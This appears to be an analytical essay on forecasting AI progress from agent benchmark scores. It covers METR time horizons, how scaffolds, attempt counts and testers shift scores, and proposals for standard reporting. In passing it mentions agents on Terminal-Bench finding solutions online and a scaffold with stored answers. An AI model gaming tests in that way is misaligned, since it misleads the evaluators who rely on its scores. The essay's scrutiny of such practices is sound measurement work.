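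In February 2026, one forecaster predicted METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single ability for each model. The forecaster then fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight recent models that METR had measured, and used that line to estimate the horizons of the two new models.

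The new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which made them difficult to compare. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 also had a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the method rated as the hardest benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex had no score on it. The first estimate therefore put Opus far ahead.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. When the forecaster added these scores, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier and SWE-bench Pro looked harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had new scores.

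METR's measurements supported the first order, with Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. METR originally put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, and a correction in March 2026 lowered it to 12. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon was 5.8 hours. Even this order is uncertain, because METR's 95% intervals overlap, running from about 5 to 66 hours for Opus and from 3 to 14 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so they had the order wrong too.

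This error came more from missing scores than from different scaffolds. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and the forecaster suspected that both companies had picked the ones where their models did best. A statistical method can adjust for a benchmark's difficulty, but it can't show that a missing score would have been low.

Donahue made a similar estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using 19 models. The preferred version used only the 14 most recent and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours. It fitted those 14 models closely (R² = 0.977), and when Donahue left out one model at a time, the typical error was 9% to 11%. But with all 19 models, the prediction was 15.9 hours using a straight line and 27.1 hours using a curve.

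Donahue used developers' own scores almost throughout, because abilities estimated from them differ by 6 to 11 points from abilities estimated from independent scores. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is only about 10 points. On Donahue's fitted line, confusing the two scales would change a time horizon by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.9, equivalent to three to six months of progress at METR's long-run doubling time.

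The prediction is hard to check because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it had at the time.

### Which score counts as the outcome

A forecasting question has to specify who may produce the winning score, which scaffold they may use, and how many attempts they get. Otherwise, the same prediction can look accurate or badly wrong depending on which score someone later chooses.

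The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
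| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Choosing a different score had the clearest effect on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Epoch AI's article first gave the result as 66.3%, and a later edit changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The year-end score therefore did not measure quite the same thing as the 24.5% that forecasters started from.

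On FrontierMath, the starting score and the result came from different testers. OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, which is 0.37 logits lower. The survey took its end-of-year result, 40.7%, from Epoch AI. If OpenAI's testing had again given a score 0.37 logits higher, the result would have been about 50%. Forecasts made after o3's announcement were around 10% too high compared with Epoch AI's result, but they would have been about right or slightly low compared with OpenAI's.

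Prediction markets copied some of the survey's questions. On Manifold, a site where users bet on outcomes, a question about the best RE-Bench score of 2025 allowed any system that worked within realistic limits and had no unfair advantage over the human participants. Both this question and the matching one, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, named AI Digest as the source of the result. Traders therefore also had to guess which scores the survey's organizers would accept. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped with the survey, made those decisions and stayed anonymous on the survey's public ranking for that reason, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

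The RE-Bench result did not fully match the question, because 1.13 was Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks. The market had a band for scores from 1.0 to 1.2, and the average across all seven would have fallen outside it if the model had averaged below about 0.68 or above about 1.38 on the other two. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an earlier check of the survey, used o4-mini's score on five tasks, read by eye from one of METR's graphs. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had tested them.

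The size of the error in one *AI 2027* prediction depends on how many attempts an agent gets at each task. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares this with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and calls progress surprisingly slow. But OpenAI's codex-1 had reached 83.9% when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. By that measure, the prediction missed by about 1 point instead of 10.5.

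The scenario gave a score for "agents" without specifying the number of attempts. The stricter reading, a single attempt, is better because eight attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one. A Manifold market on the same benchmark avoided this ambiguity by excluding scores from repeated attempts in advance.

The grade can also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained an error. The same measurements therefore show progress either about on pace or about a third slower than forecast.

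Time-horizon forecasts are also harder to check because the task suite may change. Cotra's central estimate for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the central estimate within weeks, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But METR's suite at that time could not reliably measure a 24-hour horizon. The new suite, which has longer tasks, can test the forecast only if its horizons are comparable to those from the old suite.

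### Larger forecasting errors

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers and other experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

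Todd had been more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

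The table compares these errors with differences that came from the choice of scaffold, tester or number of attempts.

| | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast and outcome** | | | |
| Todd, FrontierMath | 32% | 94% | 3.5 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% | 1.3 |
| Pimpale and colleagues' low forecast, SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| 2025 survey, Cybench | 62% | 82% | 1.0 |
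| 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified (forecast too high) | 80.9% | 88% | 0.5 |
| **Two scores for the same thing** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple and tuned scaffold | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 |
| Best agent in mid-2025, one and eight attempts | 74.5% | 83.9% | 0.6 |
| o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI and OpenAI | 18.7% | 25% | 0.4 |
| OSWorld, first and revised result | 66.3% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic | 77.8% | 80.9% | 0.2 |

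Todd's FrontierMath error is about three times as large as the widest scaffold gap in the table. If the 94% were too high by the same 0.37 logits that separated OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3, the corrected score would still be 92%. Few scaffold changes move a score by close to 62 points, the size of Todd's error. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5.

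Differences between developers' scores and independent testers' scores are usually even smaller. Donahue cites an earlier comparison of 180 pairs of scores in which developers' figures were 1.1 points higher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the Center for AI Safety's tests, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

For SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, incomparable scores could explain much or all of the error. The survey's median forecast was 0.5 logits too high, and changing the scaffold had shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by more than twice that much. Epoch AI found no convincing reason for the overshoot and suggests it may have been due to chance.

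Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. In logits, these rises are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. A forecaster who extends early scores in percentage points will therefore greatly underestimate later ones, even if every score comes from the same configuration.

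Some of the largest forecast errors did not involve benchmarks. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Revenue forecasts were also far off. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

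The survey's participants also judged their own uncertainty better on benchmarks than on revenue. They could give 80% intervals, which should contain the result 80% of the time. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue.

### What newer forecasts rely on

The AI Futures Project used to estimate when AI could replace human programmers mainly from METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be long enough, and forecasters disagree about how far the trend will speed up. The group therefore began also using AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group estimates how quickly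 the excess over 1 doubles and extends that trend.

By November, the largest single influence on the group's forecasts was an estimate by METR that did not come from a benchmark. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. All the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. They compared several methods:

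| Evidence | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Recent pace of progress, applied to AI's skill at choosing research directions | July to September 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by AI companies' own staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July to December 2027 |
| The group's earlier model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

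These methods avoid only some of the problems with agent scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, so it can inherit their mismatches. Staff reports are unverified and, according to Lifland and colleagues, may be too optimistic. METR is also uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the figure of 1.7, that range corresponds to a speed-up due to AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

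Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Naam prefers data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and compares it with time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models at 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

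These factors are much larger than the effect of most scaffolds, but they compare different kinds of work. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading. Research inside a company is messier, and some tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

A horizon 33 times shorter is about five doublings behind. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do on its new tasks, they would reach a given length about a year and a half later than the benchmark trend suggests. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If so, the delay would keep growing.

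## What forecasters should require before using a score

Revenue figures and staff surveys also have measurement problems, so forecasters will probably keep using benchmark scores. They can't re-run most agents, but they can check whether a score comes with enough information to tell which other scores it can be compared with. Researchers and public bodies have made several proposals for what to report.

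### What each proposal makes comparable

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card", a form that describes the scaffold in seven parts: the agent's working environment and limits, its tools, its memory, its rules for retrying and stopping, its logs, the checks on its output, and its permissions. Developers could still use any scaffold they liked. A reader comparing two cards can see which settings differ, but not how much each difference changes the score.

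To measure that, Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds with everything else unchanged. They did this with three models and three scaffolds, running each pair twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Adds retries and a compressed history | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% |
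| Also adds self-checks and rollback | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% |

Each model came first in one of the scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in the same scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The gap between models was small partly because Zhang and colleagues had picked three models with nearly equal scores on another coding leaderboard. Some of the changes in ranking may also be luck, since Kimi led in the second scaffold by one attempt out of 200.

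*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* adds outside help to what a report should describe. Its framework separates the model, the scaffold and the "world reference", which covers the external knowledge an agent can draw on. The accompanying template has headings for identity, policy, budget and trace. The framework was made for claims that AI has solved open mathematical problems, but outside help matters on ordinary benchmarks too, since some Terminal-Bench agents found solutions online.

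McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a score for each level of spending and comparing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets. Scores at large budgets show what a well-funded user could achieve, and those at small budgets show what almost anyone could.

Some leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the Open Agent Leaderboard, list cost beside accuracy. The Open Agent Leaderboard treats the model, tools, planning and error recovery as one system. Readers can see whether a higher-scoring agent also cost more, but a single score and its cost do not show what the agent would have scored with a larger or smaller budget.

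Finally, Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of manual reviews, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't mention, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the benchmark contains or how OpenAI checked it. Forecasters can't verify that gain, so they should leave it out of a trend.

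Only some of these ideas are in use. Several leaderboards run every model in a common scaffold or publish costs, and Terminal-Bench began requiring run records of all successful attempts. The Harness Card, the four-part template and the full audit trail are still proposals. AISI publishes score curves for its own tests, but most leaderboards still publish one number per entry.

### What public bodies recommend

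Most official guidance is voluntary, and much of it is about language models in general. The broadest agreement is *Best Practice* (2026), which the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed in July. The network recommends that grading always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best.

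The network also asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. It suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. Agent tests are outside the document's scope, but the network says many of its recommendations still apply to them. It refers readers elsewhere for advice on scaffolds.

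One of those other documents is AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. The draft covers both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In a comment, Princeton University researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation alongside accuracy. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI updates still showed no final version.

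NIST's companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of reporting results can mix up different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty. CAISI separately suggests standard rules for what agents may do in each benchmark.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer as well as their methods, settings and error ranges.

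The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can choose to sign, comes closer to an obligation. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it requires signatories to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

### One fixed scaffold or the best one for each model

The main disagreement is over whether every model should run in the same scaffold. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier.

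A fixed scaffold keeps improvements in software out of the trend. It also takes less work, since nobody has to search for the best set-up for each new model. However, it may suit some models badly. Zhang and colleagues report from HAL's results that, on the short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%, respectively. A forecaster who saw only the generalist scores would badly underestimate what either model could do. The fitted slope can also be wrong if the scaffold suits newer models better or worse than older ones.

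Choosing the best scaffold for each model avoids most of this underestimation. That matters most for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which depend on what a determined user could achieve. But the resulting trend combines gains from better models and better scaffolds, and it will be too steep if evaluators searched harder for good scaffolds for the newer models.

Tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score can also inflate that score. The international network recommends using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and saving 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark with 89 tasks, that would leave only 18 to 27 for the final score, and a score near 75% would have a standard error of 8 to 10 points. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks matters more. For small agent benchmarks, evaluators would do better to tune on separate tasks, as METR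 does.

Publishing both series costs more but solves the main problem with each. The fixed-scaffold series shows how fast the models are improving, the best-scaffold series shows what the best available agents can do, and the gap between them measures the contribution of scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, that gap was 1.2 logits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who saw the gap shrinking would not add a constant 1.2 logits to the forecast scores of future models. If the two fitted lines cross, the forecaster should not extend the best-scaffold line below the fixed-scaffold line, because anyone could switch to the fixed scaffold. An evaluator who can afford only one series should choose the one that suits the forecast.

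### A minimum record for one score

The proposals overlap enough to combine into a short record that forecasters could keep for every point on a chart, along with the model's release date. The table fills in this record for two scores from Zhang and colleagues' paper. The first is Claude Opus 4.5's 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a leaderboard entry that they cite, and the second is GLM-5.1's 65.5% in their own experiment. "Missing" means the paper does not give the information.

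| What to record | Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | GLM-5.1, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and host | Model name only. Missing: dated version, effort setting, host | Z.ai's own service, default settings, replies of up to 4,096 tokens. Missing: dated version |
| Scaffold version | The benchmark's standard scaffold, SEAL. Missing: version | Full list of features. Missing: code version |
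| Budget and stopping rule | Missing | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Attempts | Missing (one per task, according to Morph) | Two per task, averaged |
| Tasks used | Missing (the public set has 731) | 100 of 500, sampled to match the difficulty of the full set |
| Grader version | Missing | SWE-bench's own tests. Missing: version |
| Share of attempts graded | Missing | Missing (all 100 tasks submitted in both runs) |
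| Cost | Missing | $21.39 |
| Uncertainty | Missing | The two runs scored 66% and 65%. Missing: error range |
| Who ran it | Missing (probably Scale AI, the benchmark's maker) | The paper's authors, who also designed the scaffold |
| Access to run records | Missing | Full logs kept. Missing: whether outsiders can read them |

The first column has so many gaps partly because the score is second-hand. A leaderboard's own page often has details that papers and news articles leave out, so forecasters should copy scores from there. They should not treat a gap as a sign of cheating. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects information on how models were tested, a blank field means that nobody has made a claim about that item.

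Forecasters can work out some missing details themselves. For example, if the 45.9% score covers all 731 public tasks, its standard error is about 1.8 points. The missing budget is a bigger problem, because published tests on SWE-bench Pro limit agents to anywhere from 50 to 250 steps. The scaffold also affects scores. Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% on the same benchmark in Claude Code, which is 0.38 logits above the 45.9% score, or three months of progress at 1.5 logits a year.

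The second record is nearly complete, but its score is still not comparable with others on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 scored at most 63.5% in the same experiment, although OpenAI had reported 80.0% for the older GPT-5.2. The limits on steps and reply length may explain much of this difference. A forecaster with the record can see those limits and keep the scores off a chart of developers' results.

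### What to do when the record is incomplete

Few scores will have a complete record, so a forecaster who rejected every incomplete one would have little data left. The safest approach is to keep a separate series for each known combination of scaffold, budget and benchmark version, and to fit a trend to each series that is long enough. Scores with an unknown scaffold or budget can appear on the chart in a different colour without affecting the fitted lines.

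When evaluators switch to a new scaffold or budget, they should run more than one model in both the old and new configurations, because the effect of the switch can differ between models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, moving from the minimal scaffold to the most elaborate one added 0.35 logits for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 but 0.54 for GLM-5.1. An evaluator who relied on only one of these models would have made a correction equivalent to either 2.8 or 4.3 months of progress, depending on the model. The models run in both configurations should include at least one older and one newer model, since the effect may change as models improve.

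If nobody has run such an overlap, forecasters can add the unknown offset to the trend line:

y = a + b·t + u·s + e

Here s is 0 for scores from the old scaffold and 1 for scores from the new one, and u is the offset between them. In principle, forecasters can estimate u from the data, but the estimate is poor when the series is short because the date and the scaffold change together. With the five dates of the earlier worked example and noise of 0.25 logits per score, the estimate of u would have a standard error of 0.46, so even a true offset of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

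It is therefore better to take a range for u from controlled experiments and refit the line for several values within it. For two complete, general scaffolds, 0 to 0.5 logits is a reasonable range. For a simple scaffold and a heavily tuned one, it should extend to at least 1.2. The next table does this for the worked example, in which the last two scores came from a tuned scaffold and the true offset was 0.8:

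| Assumed offset | Plain scaffold reaches 97% | Tuned scaffold reaches 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 years | 2.34 years |
| 0.4 | 2.62 years | 2.39 years |
| 0.8 | 2.98 years | 2.45 years |
| 1.2 | 3.49 years | 2.54 years |

The forecast for the tuned scaffold changes by only 0.2 years over the whole range, while the forecast for the plain scaffold changes by more than a year. The tuned forecast changes less because the newest scores come from that scaffold, so the line needs little correction near the end. A forecaster with a mixed series can therefore predict the configuration behind the newest scores much more confidently than any other.

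Forecasting questions need similar care. "How high will Terminal-Bench scores be in 2027?" is too vague. A better question would be "What will be the highest average success rate on single attempts shown on the official Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard at midnight UTC on 31 December 2027?" It should also name a scaffold if the forecast is about models, and specify how it resolves if the leaderboard closes or its maintainers change the tasks.

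Forecasters should also publish their result with and without unverified scores. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 trend fitted at the start used the leaderboard's 83.2% for GPT-5.5 and reached 95% in late July 2027. If it had used OpenAI's own figure of 88.0%, neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-6 Astra would have set a record. A line through the two remaining records would have reached 95% in about September 2026, when the best score on the leaderboard was 87.4%. One self-reported score would have made the forecast date about ten months earlier. Few cases will be this extreme, but readers need both dates to see how much a forecast depends on such a score.

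### Objections to stricter requirements

Keeping the record takes little extra work because evaluation software already logs much of the necessary information. Extra runs, however, can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues list $216 for their nine combinations of model and scaffold, but they used strict limits and only 100 tasks. A full run of Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost about $6,200. At that price, the four runs needed to test two models in two scaffolds would cost about $25,000. Evaluators could reduce this cost by linking scaffolds with cheaper models or a subset of tasks, but the offset would be less precise.

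The international network leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritize, and whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice. For trend forecasts, forecasters should first require disclosure of the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and the name of the tester. These account for many of the largest known differences between scores, and developers can disclose all four without rerunning tests.

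Forecasters mostly need to know whether two scores came from the same scaffold. If a company objects that its prompts and tools are trade secrets, it can show this with a version number or a code fingerprint, without revealing how the scaffold works. A version number would not reveal cheating such as OB-1's stored solutions. ISED suggests giving sensitive details only to trusted parties, such as government institutes or independent oversight bodies. Such a party could inspect a private scaffold and confirm that it contains no answers.

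Publishing run records conflicts with keeping test answers secret, because records of successful attempts contain working solutions that later models may memorize. ISED argues that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large share of the test set. But outsiders found the ungraded conversations on HAL because its records were public. A benchmark could publish complete records for some tasks and keep the others private, with an outside auditor checking the private ones. If scores rose much faster on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, leaked answers would be a likely reason.

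NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that the first phase accepts only a few outside models. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results, so forecasters can't yet use them in place of public leaderboards.

A required scaffold could also become outdated. ISED warns that overly rigid standards may encourage gaming or limit innovation, and Zhang and colleagues worry that a locked scaffold would slow improvements in agent software. This is a good reason to standardize the record and let developers change the scaffold. Even a fixed scaffold needs maintenance. For example, OpenAI broke several of HAL's scaffolds when it removed a setting from its interface. Each year, evaluators could test a few old and new models in a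 current alternative. If switching from the alternative to the fixed scaffold lowers the newest models' scores much more than the older models' scores, evaluators should replace the fixed scaffold. They could use the same runs to link the old series of scores to the new one.
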